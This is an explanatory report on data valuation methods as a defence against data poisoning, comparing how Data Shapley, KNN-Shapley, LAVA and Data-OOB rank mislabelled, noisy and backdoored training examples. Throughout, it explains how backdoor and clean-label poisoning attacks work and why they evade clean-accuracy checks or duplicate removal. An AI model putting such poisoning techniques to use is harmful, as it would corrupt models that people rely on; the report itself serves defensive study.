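# Data valuation as a defence against data poisoning: finding bad examples, noisy cells and backdoor triggers

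## What are data poisoning and data valuation?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Data valuation gives each training example a number for how much it helps or harms the trained model. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) wanted a fair way to compensate people for their records. Because harmful examples get negative values, data valuation could also help flag poisoned ones.

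Poisoning is possible because the people who build datasets take material from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attackers who leave corrupted data on the web for a harvesting program to collect from attackers who can send it directly to a chatbot, a spam filter or a database of user profiles. In one example, an attacker attacks SpamBayes, an email filter, by filling messages that will be labelled as spam with words typical of legitimate mail. The retrained filter then gives ordinary mail a higher spam score. This attack is untargeted because it degrades the model broadly, whereas a targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on particular inputs, such as one person's pronunciation of one digit. Attackers can poison tables as well as text and images, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, mentions attacks on healthcare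 and business applications that use tabular data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies poisoning as a data-to-model attack, along with harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks.

In this report, an example is one training item, such as a table row, an image or a document, together with its label. A cell is one feature of an example, such as a table entry, a patch of pixels or a word.

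### Kinds of bad data

Suppose a lender trains a model to predict whether applicants will repay. The rows are invented.

| Row | Age | Income | Years in job | Branch code | Label | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 52,000 | 9 | 12 | repaid | none |
| 2 | 38 | 61,000 | 11 | 30 | defaulted | mislabelled: this borrower repaid |
| 3 | 52 | −1 | 24 | 18 | repaid | noisy cell: income |
| 4 | 23 | 9,000 | 0 | 77 | repaid | backdoored: this borrower defaulted |
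| 5 | 36 | 24,000 | 3 | 77 | repaid | clean-label poisoned: this borrower did repay |

Row 2 may be a clerical error or deliberate tampering, and it would look the same either way. The error in row 3 is accidental and affects only the income cell. Sun, Shen and Kwon (2024) use a similar hypothetical table in *2D-OOB* to argue that discarding a whole row because of one bad cell wastes data, which matters when each row is expensive to collect.

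Row 4 has a trigger, the branch code 77, and a false label. A model trained on enough such rows learns to predict "will repay" whenever the branch code is 77, whatever the other cells contain. This behaviour is called a backdoor, and it appears only when the input contains the trigger. Row 5 has the same trigger but a true label, so an auditor who checks the row against the lender's records finds nothing wrong.

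The same faults are easy to see in a tiny image, where 9 stands for a bright pixel and 0 for a dark one:

```
0 0 9 0 0
0 0 9 0 0
0 0 9 0 0
0 0 9 0 0
0 0 9 0 9
```

Without the bright pixel in the bottom right corner, this image is a plain handwritten 1. If that plain 1 is labelled 7, it is a mislabelled example. If a dirty scanner lit the corner pixel and the label is still 1, the image has a noisy cell. If an attacker lit the pixel and changed the label to 7, the image is a backdoored example. A clean-label version of this attack would add the corner pixel to a real 7 and keep the label 7.

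In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran almost exactly this attack on a standard set of handwritten digits, with one bright pixel as the trigger, for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. On clean images, the backdoored network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. On triggered images, the network missed the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. They repeated the attack on US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, while the network classified 90.3% of the stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. A test on clean images alone therefore gives the defender no warning. Any damage from ordinary noise and wrong labels, by contrast, lowers accuracy on clean data, so a clean test can detect it.

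Clean-label poisoning takes more work than the toy image suggests. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, first tried stamping the trigger on correctly labelled images and leaving it at that. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack worked more than half the time for only one class. A model that can recognise a bird from the bird has little reason to rely on a mark in the corner. So they made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger, either by blending them towards another class with a generative model or by applying a small perturbation $x'$ of the original $x$ that maximises a separate classifier's loss:

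$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $\theta$ the classifier's parameters, and $\varepsilon$ a limit that keeps the picture plausible to a human. In the lending table, the attacker would want row 5 to be a borrower whose other cells give little evidence for either label. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label backdoors need a higher share of poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels, and still succeed less often.

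Some clean-label attacks use no trigger. In the feature-collision attacks that Goldblum and colleagues review, the attacker makes small changes to training images until their internal representations in a network are close to that of one chosen test image. The trained model then misclassifies that test image.

### What the defender holds

Claims about a defence mean little until one knows what the defender has in hand, and the literature is not always careful about this.

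Data valuation assumes the defender has the training data and can rank and inspect it. A defender who outsourced the training may have only the finished model, and Goldblum and colleagues describe defences for that case. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for the smallest change that pushes images into each class and treats an unusually small change as a likely trigger. It needs the model's parameters and some clean images, but not the poisoned dataset. To check a single suspect input at deployment, a method called STRIP mixes it with harmless inputs. If the prediction hardly ever changes, a small part of the suspect input is probably controlling the output.

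Many valuation methods also need a clean validation set, which is a held-out set of trusted examples without triggers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists limited access to such data among the practical constraints on defenders. Even a small set can help against crude attacks. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by loss, which measures how badly each label fitted the classifier's prediction. The 50,000 included 100 backdoored images with false labels, and about 20 of these were among the 300 images with the highest losses. They stood out because their labels were false, and a clean-label attack avoids this by using poisoned images with correct labels.

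A triggered input is an input that contains the trigger and on which the model has visibly misbehaved. It is the most informative thing a defender can have, and probably the hardest to get. The defender usually has none before an attack becomes apparent.

### Utility, marginal contribution and the Shapley value

To value an example one needs a utility function, a measure of how good a model is. Write $V(S)$ for the performance of a model trained on the subset $S$ of the training data, often its accuracy on the clean validation set. The marginal contribution of example $i$ to $S$ is the change that follows from adding it:

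$$V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)$$

The obvious shortcut is leave-one-out: remove $i$ from the full dataset, retrain, and record the loss in performance. Ghorbani and Zou reject it as unfair and set three conditions of their own:

- An example that never changes performance, whichever subset it joins, gets the value zero.
- Two examples that contribute equally to every subset get equal values.
- If the utility is a sum of two scores, an example's value is the sum of its values under each score.

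Up to a constant factor, one formula meets all three. It is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players; here the training examples are the players. For a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples, the Data Shapley value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

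The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts the subsets of a given size. So the formula averages the marginal contribution within each size, from the empty set up to everything except $i$, then averages over the sizes. With the constant $1/n$, the values add up to the performance of a model trained on the full dataset minus that of an untrained model.

Take three examples. Example $b$ is an exact copy of $a$, and $c$ is mislabelled. The accuracies are invented:

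| Training subset | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (guessing) | 0.50 |
| $a$ | 0.80 |
| $b$ | 0.80 |
| $c$ | 0.41 |
| $a, b$ | 0.80 |
| $a, c$ | 0.65 |
| $b, c$ | 0.65 |
| $a, b, c$ | 0.65 |

For $a$, the contribution to the empty set is 0.30. Added to $b$ it contributes nothing, and added to $c$ it contributes 0.24, which makes an average of 0.12 for subsets of size one. Added to $b$ and $c$ together it contributes nothing. Hence

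$$\phi_a=\tfrac{1}{3}(0.30+0.12+0)=0.14$$

and $b$, by symmetry, also gets 0.14. For the mislabelled example,

$$\phi_c=\tfrac{1}{3}(-0.09-0.15-0.15)=-0.13$$

The three values sum to 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15, as they should. A defender who inspects the lowest values first starts with $c$.

Leave-one-out gives $c$ a score of −0.15, so it also identifies the bad label. But it gives both $a$ and $b$ zero, because either one alone provides all the benefit and removing the other changes nothing. Leave-one-out can miss poisoned examples for the same reason. If two identical poisoned examples are each enough to do the damage, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value avoids this by also counting the subsets that contain only one of them.

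Exact calculation is infeasible for real datasets, because the number of accuracies needed grows from eight for three examples to more than a million for twenty. Ghorbani and Zou approximate the values by adding examples one at a time in a random order, recording each change in performance, and averaging over many orders. Within an order, they stop retraining once performance is close to that of the full dataset, and count the remaining contributions as zero. Other methods avoid the repeated retraining, such as Data-OOB, which scores every example from a single ensemble of models. Data Shapley remains the usual reference point, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes it as increasingly a standard tool for judging data quality.

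An example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the utility function and the rest of the dataset. The choice of utility function is a particular problem for detecting poisoning. If $V$ is accuracy on clean data, a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged has little effect on $V$, and row 4 of the lending table can get a value near zero, as can thousands of redundant but legitimate rows. A defender who has triggered inputs can add the model's behaviour on them to the utility, and the third condition then allows the two parts of each value to be computed separately. Without triggered inputs, the defender can compute only the part based on clean accuracy.

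### Flagging, locating and tracing

One score per row is enough to flag an example, such as row 4 of the table, as suspect. It is not enough to locate the cells at fault, such as the 77 in row 4 or the −1 in row 3. Sun and colleagues note that conventional data valuation can likewise at most identify poisoned examples, not the triggers within them. Methods such as 2D-Shapley and their own 2D-OOB address this by valuing individual cells. There may also be no trigger in the data to locate. Goldblum and colleagues describe a text attack whose poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger's words, so an inspector could flag every poisoned sentence and still not learn what activates the backdoor.

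Tracing, also called query-based attribution, works in the opposite direction. It starts with a bad output, such as a loan approved for an applicant who plainly could not repay, and looks for the training examples that produced it. It can be used only after someone has noticed a bad output.

### Measuring success

Suppose a training set has ten examples, two of them poisoned, and the defender inspects them from lowest value to highest. The poisoned examples are first and fourth in this order.

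The detection curve plots the share of bad items found against the share of all items inspected. Here it reaches 50% after one inspection, stays flat, and reaches 100% after four. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.80 if straight lines join the points. Random inspection gives 0.5 on average. A perfect ranking, with the poisoned examples at positions 1 and 2, gives 0.90 rather than 1 because finding two items takes at least two inspections. The highest possible AUC is 1 minus half the share of bad items, so it was 0.98 when Sun and colleagues corrupted 4% of the cells in a table.

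Precision is the share of inspected items that are bad, and recall is the share of bad items found. A defender who stops after one inspection has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%; after four, the figures are 50% and 100%. In the trusted-set experiment of Turner and colleagues, 20 hits in 300 inspections give a precision of about 7% and a recall of 20%. This is far better than chance, since 300 random picks would have found fewer than one poisoned image on average. Some experiments report the area under the precision-recall curve, which differs from the AUC above. Random inspection scores roughly the share of bad items on this measure, so with 10% of labels flipped, a score of 0.5 is far better than chance.

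Attack success rate measures how often the trigger works on the trained model, not how well the search finds bad examples. Suppose we train a model on the ten examples and test it on 100 inputs, 20 of which already belong to the class the attacker wants. We add the trigger to the other 80. If the model puts 72 of those 80 in the attacker's class, the attack success rate is 90%. Turner and colleagues define the rate this way. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues counts all 100 inputs, so even a model that classified every input correctly would score 20%, because 20 of the inputs do belong to the attacker's class.

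The attack success rate can stay high after retraining even when recall is high. A defender who deletes 90% of the poisoned examples has a recall of 90%, but the trigger still works if the remaining 10% are enough to install the backdoor.

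## How well do data values find mislabelled examples?

Row 2 of the lending table belongs to a borrower who repaid but is labelled "defaulted". Most similar rows are labelled "repaid", so training on row 2 makes a model slightly more likely to predict default for people who will repay. This lowers accuracy on the validation set, so the row's marginal contributions are mostly negative and its value is low. A wrong label can also be detected without a validation set, because models trained without row 2 will mostly predict "repaid" for it, which contradicts the label.

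Data Shapley, Data Banzhaf and KNN-Shapley rely on the first effect, and Data-OOB relies on the second. LAVA compares the training data directly with the validation data, without training a model.

### Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf

Data Shapley needs a clean validation set and many rounds of training. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, a benchmark of eleven valuation methods, add the examples in at least 300 random orders. They stop once ten independent sets of estimates agree, or after 10,000 orders. For 1,000 examples, 300 orders could require 300,000 rounds of training, although cutting an order short once accuracy levels off saves some of them. Kwon and Zou (2023), in *Data-OOB*, note that most existing work has therefore kept to datasets of 1,000 examples or fewer. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, reduce the computation for a related problem,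 valuing each training example's contribution to a single prediction. They train one extra model to predict these values, so a new test input needs no retraining.

Data Banzhaf also averages marginal contributions, but it gives every subset the same weight:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value gives every subset size the same weight, so each very small or very large subset counts for far more than one of middling size. The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values hardly matters with three examples. The mislabelled example $c$ from the earlier calculation has a Banzhaf value of −0.135 and a Shapley value of −0.13. But more than 99% of all subsets of 1,000 examples contain between 450 and 550 examples, so the choice matters a lot for a dataset of that size. The Banzhaf value then depends almost entirely on what an example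 adds to about half of the dataset.

Data Banzhaf is attractive because its values are stable. Training involves chance, and *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) describes Banzhaf values as more robust across model runs than Monte Carlo Shapley values. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which adding a clump of randomly labelled points to a small dataset leaves the Banzhaf values of the original points unchanged but lowers their total Shapley value by over 25%.

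The same averaging probably makes Data Banzhaf a weak detector. One wrong label among 500 examples rarely changes a prediction, and with the 100 validation examples that Jiang and colleagues use, accuracy can only change in steps of one percentage point. Data Banzhaf needs the same clean validation set as Data Shapley. The computation required depends on how many random subsets the defender samples, since a separate model must be trained on each. The benchmarks below use 1,000 subsets.

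### KNN-Shapley

A k-nearest-neighbours (KNN) classifier has no training stage and labels an input by looking at the $k$ training examples closest to it. In KNN-Shapley, the utility is the share of a validation example's $k$ nearest neighbours that have the same label as it, and the exact Shapley value for this utility has a short formula.

Take one validation example and sort the $n$ training examples from nearest to farthest. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th nearest has the validation example's label, and 0 otherwise. The calculation starts at the far end and works inwards:

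$$v_n=\frac{m_n}{n},\qquad v_i=v_{i+1}+\frac{m_i-m_{i+1}}{\max(k,i)}$$

Suppose the validation example is an applicant who repaid, $k$ is 1, and there are six training rows. The nearest row is mislabelled "defaulted". The next two are correctly labelled "repaid", and the last three are correctly labelled "defaulted". The three farthest rows each get 0. The third-nearest row gets $0+\tfrac{1}{3}$, and the second-nearest gets the same because it has the same label. The mislabelled row gets $\tfrac{1}{3}-1=-\tfrac{2}{3}$. A defender repeats this for every validation example and averages each row's values.

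KNN-Shapley needs a clean validation set and sorts the training data once for each validation example. It is very fast when the validation set is small, but becomes slow when the validation set grows with the training set. In a timing test by Kwon and Zou with 500,000 training examples, 100 features and 10,000 validation examples, it ran for more than 24 hours. Its values describe how useful an example is to a KNN classifier, which may not be the model the defender intends to deploy. For images and text, researchers usually measure distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network produces for each input.

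### LAVA

LAVA compares datasets by optimal transport. Think of the training set and the validation set as two piles of sand. The transport cost is the least work needed to move the first pile into the shape of the second, where moving a grain between two examples costs more if the examples differ more. LAVA scores an example by how fast this cost changes as the example gets more weight:

$$\phi_i=h_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}h_j$$

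Here $h_i$ comes from the solution of the transport problem and measures how much the transport distance changes when example $i$ gets slightly more weight. An example that increases the distance is unlike the validation data, so it ranks as suspect. LAVA therefore needs clean validation data, but the only computation it requires is solving the transport problem. Whether it detects a wrong label depends on how much weight the chosen measure of difference gives to labels relative to features.

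### Data-OOB

Data-OOB needs no validation set. It uses a bagging model, an ensemble of many simple models, typically decision trees. Each tree trains on its own bootstrap sample of $n$ random draws, with replacement, from the $n$ training examples. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the examples. These are "out of bag" for that tree, and its predictions for them are a fair test because it was not trained on their labels.

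The out-of-bag score of example $i$, with features $x_i$ and label $y_i$, is

$$\psi_i=\frac{\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}(w_{bi}=0)\,T\big(y_i,\hat f_b(x_i)\big)}{\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}(w_{bi}=0)}$$

$B$ is the number of trees, $\hat f_b$ is tree $b$, and $w_{bi}$ is the number of copies of example $i$ in that tree's sample. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(w_{bi}=0)$ is 1 if the example is not in the tree's sample and 0 otherwise. For classification, $T$ is 1 when the prediction equals the recorded label and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of out-of-bag trees that predict the recorded label.

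Here is the calculation for rows 1 and 2 of the lending table, with six invented trees. Row 1 is correctly labelled "repaid", and row 2 is wrongly labelled "defaulted".

| Tree | Copies of row 1 | Prediction for row 1 | Copies of row 2 | Prediction for row 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | repaid | 1 | not used |
| 2 | 2 | not used | 0 | repaid |
| 3 | 0 | repaid | 0 | repaid |
| 4 | 1 | not used | 0 | defaulted |
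| 5 | 0 | defaulted | 2 | not used |
| 6 | 0 | repaid | 0 | repaid |

Four trees were trained without row 1, and three of them predict its label, so $\psi_1=3/4=0.75$. Four trees were also trained without row 2, but only tree 4 predicts its label, so $\psi_2=1/4=0.25$. With 1,000 trees, about 370 would score each row.

All of this requires only one ensemble. Kwon and Zou trained the ensemble and scored a million examples with 100 features in under 2.25 hours on a single processor. If the ensemble already exists, the extra work is small. For 100,000 examples with ten features, it took 13% as long as training the forest.

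Data-OOB measures whether an example's label agrees with what other examples would predict, rather than how the example changes performance, as a Shapley value does. Kwon and Zou defend this partly on the grounds that nobody has shown that fairness conditions from game theory are the right ones for machine learning. They also prove that when two examples differ enough in their influence on the ensemble's overall out-of-bag accuracy, Data-OOB ranks them in the same order as that influence.

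### Label-flip experiments

The standard test is to flip some labels at random, compute the values without telling the method which labels are wrong, and see how low the flipped examples rank. Sun and colleagues, in an appendix to the 2D-OOB paper, did this with 12 tabular datasets. They took 1,000 training examples from each, flipped 10% of the labels to the other class, and repeated the experiment 30 times. Data-OOB used 1,000 decision trees. Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf also used decision trees as their models, which makes the comparison fairer. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve:

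| Dataset | Data-OOB | Data Shapley | KNN-Shapley | Data Banzhaf | LAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lawschool | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| gas_drift | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| pol | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| nomao | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| musk | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 2dplanes | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| MiniBooNE | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
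| fried | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| vehicle_sensIT | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| electricity | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| creditcard | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| jannis | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Data-OOB scores highest on every dataset. The cell values of 2D-OOB, averaged over each row, do almost as well, at 0.71. Random inspection would score about 0.1 on this measure, not the 0.5 given in the paper's caption, so Data Banzhaf's 0.28 is well above chance and LAVA is barely above it.

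How well data values find flipped labels depends as much on the dataset as on the method. On lawschool, a defender could find practically every flipped label by inspecting the lowest-ranked tenth of the data. On jannis, the defender would have to check many correct examples even with the best method.

Kwon and Zou ran a similar test earlier, also with 10% of labels wrong, and got less one-sided results. They used a clustering algorithm to split each set of values into a low and a high cluster, and treated the low cluster as the suspected errors. They then computed the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, which is high only when both are high. With 1,000 training examples, Data-OOB scored 0.73 on pol against 0.50 for Data Shapley, but it did not have the top score on four of the 12 datasets. One of these was covertype, where it scored 0.40 against 0.51 for KNN-Shapley. With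 10,000 examples, Data-OOB had the top score on every dataset except covertype, where it lost by 0.47 to 0.66. Data Shapley was too slow to include at that size.

Jiang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using six tabular datasets, two text datasets and one image dataset. Each had 1,000 training and 100 validation examples, with between 5% and 20% of the labels wrong. They repeated each experiment 50 times and used the same clustering and F1 score. Data-OOB scored highest on most datasets. On MiniBooNE, a particle physics dataset, it scored 0.65 at 20% noise, against 0.53 for KNN-Shapley and 0.29 for random values. Data Shapley and KNN-Shapley were in a middle group, while LAVA, Data Banzhaf and leave-one-out did about as well as random values.

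The ranking changed when Jiang and colleagues left the labels alone and added random errors to the features of whole examples. LAVA then generally did best, probably because its default measure of difference is sensitive to features, although its results varied a lot between datasets. LAVA could therefore still help a defender who suspects corrupted measurements, despite doing poorly on flipped labels. Jiang and colleagues also found that KNN-Shapley and LAVA were the fastest methods and Data Shapley was among the slowest.

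These three experiments are not independent, because Yongchan Kwon is an author of all three papers and helped to invent Data-OOB. A comparison by outside researchers would be stronger evidence, though this is no reason to disbelieve the numbers.

An independent comparison by Zhang and colleagues did not include Data-OOB. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in samples from 12 datasets. KNN-Shapley did best, with an average F1 score of 0.33, followed by influence functions at about 0.30. LAVA averaged 0.11 and random values 0.05. Influence functions use gradients to estimate how the model would change without an example. In the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, influence functions had done no better than random values, even though Zhang and colleagues say they used that group's code. The two papers describe the method differently, which may explain some of the difference in results.

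However, the 2026 figures are weak evidence. Recall is about twice precision throughout the tables, so the search seems to have flagged twice as many examples as had flipped labels. If so, no method could have scored above 0.67. The recall figures also move in steps consistent with only about 11 flipped labels per run.

Zhang and colleagues compared KNN-Shapley with values based on a stricter utility, which counts only whether the majority of the $k$ neighbours is right. KNN-Shapley found more of the flipped labels. But when the researchers changed the labels of the examples with the lowest KNN-Shapley values, accuracy often stayed the same for the first few, because correctly labelled neighbours already outvoted them. The stricter utility found fewer flipped labels but more examples whose correction raised accuracy. If each check takes an expert's time, a defender who cares about the model's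 accuracy might prefer the stricter utility.

### Does a negative value mean a bad example?

A defender can inspect examples in order of their value and stop when time runs out, but deleting bad examples automatically requires a cutoff. Zero is not a useful cutoff for Data-OOB, because its scores run from 0 to 1. For Shapley values, zero has a meaning, but it still does not cleanly separate harmful examples from useful ones.

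Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* that harmful training examples can have positive values. They took 10,000 training examples from SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, sorted them by KNN-Shapley value, and split them into 20 equal groups. They then removed one group at a time and counted it as harmful if the accuracy of a KNN classifier rose. There were 1,452 examples with negative values, but another 4,548 with positive values were in harmful groups. Removing the examples with negative values raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%, and also removing the 4,548 with positive values raised it to 89.8%.

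The six-row example shows where the inflation comes from. With one validation applicant who repaid, the mislabelled row had a value of −2/3. Now add four validation applicants who defaulted, and suppose the mislabelled row is fifth-nearest to each of them. Its label matches theirs, and the farthest row's does not, so the formula gives it $+\tfrac{1}{5}$ each time. Its average value is now

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\left(-\tfrac{2}{3}+4\cdot\tfrac{1}{5}\right)\approx 0.03$$

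This value is positive, even though the row makes the classifier wrong about the applicant who repaid and doesn't change its predictions for the other four. The credit comes largely from tiny subsets. In a subset with fewer than $k$ examples, a new example cannot displace a better neighbour, so it gains credit if its label matches the validation example's and loses nothing if it does not. Every example therefore receives a little credit from each validation example with the same label, however far away.

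Yang and colleagues reply with calibrated KNN-Shapley, which excludes subsets of fewer than $T$ examples. In the calculation, the $T$ farthest training examples get zero and the recursion starts closer in:

$$v_{n-T}=\frac{m_{n-T}}{n-T}$$

After that, the calculation proceeds as before. They set $T=n-2k$, so only the $2k$ nearest training examples can get a nonzero value from a given validation example. In the example above, $k$ is 1, so only the two nearest rows count. The mislabelled row gets $\tfrac{1}{2}-1=-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for the applicant who repaid and 0 for each of the four who defaulted. Its average is −0.1, which is now negative, as it should be for a mislabelled row.

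On nine image, text and tabular datasets, KNN-Shapley gave positive values to an average of 56% of harmful examples, compared with 10% for the calibrated version. Removing every example with a negative value raised average accuracy from 82.9% on the full data to 86.5% with KNN-Shapley and 89.6% with calibration. Calibration also improves the ranking. When Yang and colleagues removed the lowest-valued 30% under each method, regardless of sign, accuracy was 89.8% with calibration and 86.4% without it. However, the measure of misplaced examples is crude and varies with the number of groups used. On SST-2, it is 56% with 100 groups but 76% when calculated from the researchers' counts for 20 groups.

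"Harmful" here means only that a KNN classifier does better without the group. The SST-2 labels had not been tampered with, and it is unlikely that 6,000 of 10,000 were wrong. Calibration gives a better rule for deciding which examples to leave out of a KNN classifier, but a negative value still does not show that a label is wrong.

### Correct examples that look mislabelled

Results on jannis and creditcard are probably weak because some correct labels are hard to predict. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical recorded features, and 70 repaid while 30 defaulted. Flipping 10% of the labels in each group changes 7 "repaid" labels to "defaulted" and 3 "defaulted" labels to "repaid". Now 34 rows are labelled "defaulted", 27 of them correctly. Since the rows have identical features, no score based on these features and labels can separate the 7 errors from the 27 true defaults. An inspector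 who checks all 34 has a precision of 21% and misses the 3 false "repaid" labels, which are equally hard to distinguish from the 63 true ones.

Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Calibrated KNN-Shapley gave most of the flipped images values of zero or below, but it also gave such values to some correctly labelled images. The examples they show have dark backgrounds that make the object hard to recognise. Deleting such images could leave a model with fewer difficult examples to train on.

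A defender can use low Data-OOB scores to find suspect examples, but high scores do not reliably identify the examples most worth keeping. Jiang and colleagues removed the highest-valued examples first, which should make accuracy fall quickly if those examples are the most helpful. When they ranked examples by Data-OOB, accuracy often fell more slowly than when they removed examples at random. A high out-of-bag score means that other examples already predict the label well, so the example may add little.

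Correctly labelled examples from small groups are also at risk of being flagged, for a related reason. Suppose most low-income applicants in a dataset defaulted, but low-income seasonal workers usually repaid. If the dataset contains only a handful of seasonal workers, many trees will learn the general rule and miss the exception, and the workers' correct labels will get low out-of-bag scores. A validation set helps only if it contains people like them. The reported results of the label-flip experiments above don't include how often correct examples from small groups were flagged, which is a serious gap for anyone who plans to delete data automatically.

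There is some indirect evidence about false alarms. When Kwon and Zou kept only the top 20% of MiniBooNE examples by KNN-Shapley value, one of the two classes disappeared, although the full dataset is evenly balanced. They attribute this to KNN-Shapley giving high values to examples surrounded by others of the same class. Zhang and colleagues varied the class balance and removed the highest-valued examples. Their Banzhaf values still performed well except under extreme imbalance, such as one minority example for every ten in the majority. They did not flip labels in that test, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

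Systematic errors are worse for the defender than random ones. All the experiments above flip labels at random, which leaves correct labels in the majority almost everywhere. Suppose a clerk recorded every self-employed borrower as having defaulted. Trees trained without a particular self-employed borrower still learn the false rule from the others, so they predict the false label and the row gets a high out-of-bag score. If the clerk recorded a few correctly, those rows look mislabelled. KNN-Shapley and Data Shapley have a better chance of finding the errors, provided the validation set includes self-employed borrowers with correct labels.

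*CAVA* (2026) shows this reversal clearly on images with complementary labels, each of which names a class that the image does not belong to. A complementary label is wrong when it names the image's true class. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every wrong label ranks above every valid one, KNN-Shapley scored between 0.000 and 0.005 in all eight settings. This makes sense because a picture of a cat with the label "cat" helps a KNN classifier recognise cats, even if the label was meant to name something the picture does not show.

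Data-OOB's ranking reversed as the amount of noise increased. On CIFAR-10, it ranked the wrong labels perfectly (1.000) when they made up 5% of the data, but almost perfectly backwards at 15%. The turning point is 10%, which is one divided by the number of classes. At 5%, "cat" is the rarest label among cat pictures, so the trees seldom predict it, but at 15% it is the most common single label, and the trees' predictions match the errors.

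Exact copies can protect a random error in much the same way. If a mislabelled row has one duplicate with the same false label, about 63% of the trees that missed the row will have learned from its copy. With three duplicates the figure is about 95%, and the out-of-bag score climbs towards that of a correct example. Kwon and Zou acknowledge this and suggest removing duplicates first, but someone who changes an unimportant cell in each copy would get past a simple check for duplicates.

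## Can backdoored examples be found before the trigger is known?

Data-OOB can miss a mislabelled row if the training set contains copies of it. It can also miss poisoned examples that share a trigger, even if they otherwise look different, because a model that learns the trigger from some of them will predict the false labels of the rest. Data Shapley and other methods based on clean accuracy can miss poisoned examples because a backdoor hardly affects clean accuracy.

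### The clean-accuracy blind spot

Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, added a patch to some of the images in CIFAR-10 and gave them the attacker's label. As they raised the poisoned share from 0.5% to 5%, the attack success rate rose from 97.1% to 99.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.21% to 93.04%, which chance in training could explain. Even if the poison caused the whole drop, the 2,250 extra poisoned images lowered accuracy by an average of less than 0.0001 percentage points each, while one of the 10,000 test images accounts for 0.01 points.

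*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compares eight attacks. All eight backdoored models had between 86.2% and 87.1% accuracy on clean images, but their accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 75.6% down to 10.7%, which is about what guessing would give.

A false label does some harm before a model has learned the trigger, so a poisoned example's Shapley value need not be exactly zero. Take 1,000 lending rows, a hundred of them poisoned like row 4, and suppose that row 4 lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point whenever it joins a subset of fewer than 50 rows. In larger subsets, the model has seen enough poisoned rows to tie the false label to branch 77, and row 4 costs nothing. (These numbers are invented.) Data Shapley gives each subset size the same weight, so row 4 gets

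$$\frac{50}{1000}\times(-1)=-0.05$$

percentage points. Row 2, which is mislabelled but has no trigger, keeps doing harm in the larger subsets. If it costs 0.1 points there, its value is −0.05 − 0.095 = −0.145. Data Banzhaf depends almost entirely on subsets of about 500 rows, so it gives row 4 a value of about zero and row 2 about −0.1. Either method would send the inspector to the clerical error first. Row 5 is better hidden still. Its label is true, so in small subsets it teaches the model something correct and can earn a positive value.

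KNN-Shapley has no training stage, so it cannot learn a trigger. If row 4 is still closest to other low-income defaulters after the attacker changes its branch code, its label conflicts with theirs, and it should get a low value for the same reason as row 2. LAVA is less promising, since it was barely better than chance at finding flipped labels.

A clean-label attack removes most of this conflict. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a related filter, Deep k-NN, which flags an image whose label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. They used clean-label attacks without a trigger, each with 500 poisoned images. The filter found an average of 19 to 219 of the 500 images, depending on the attack.

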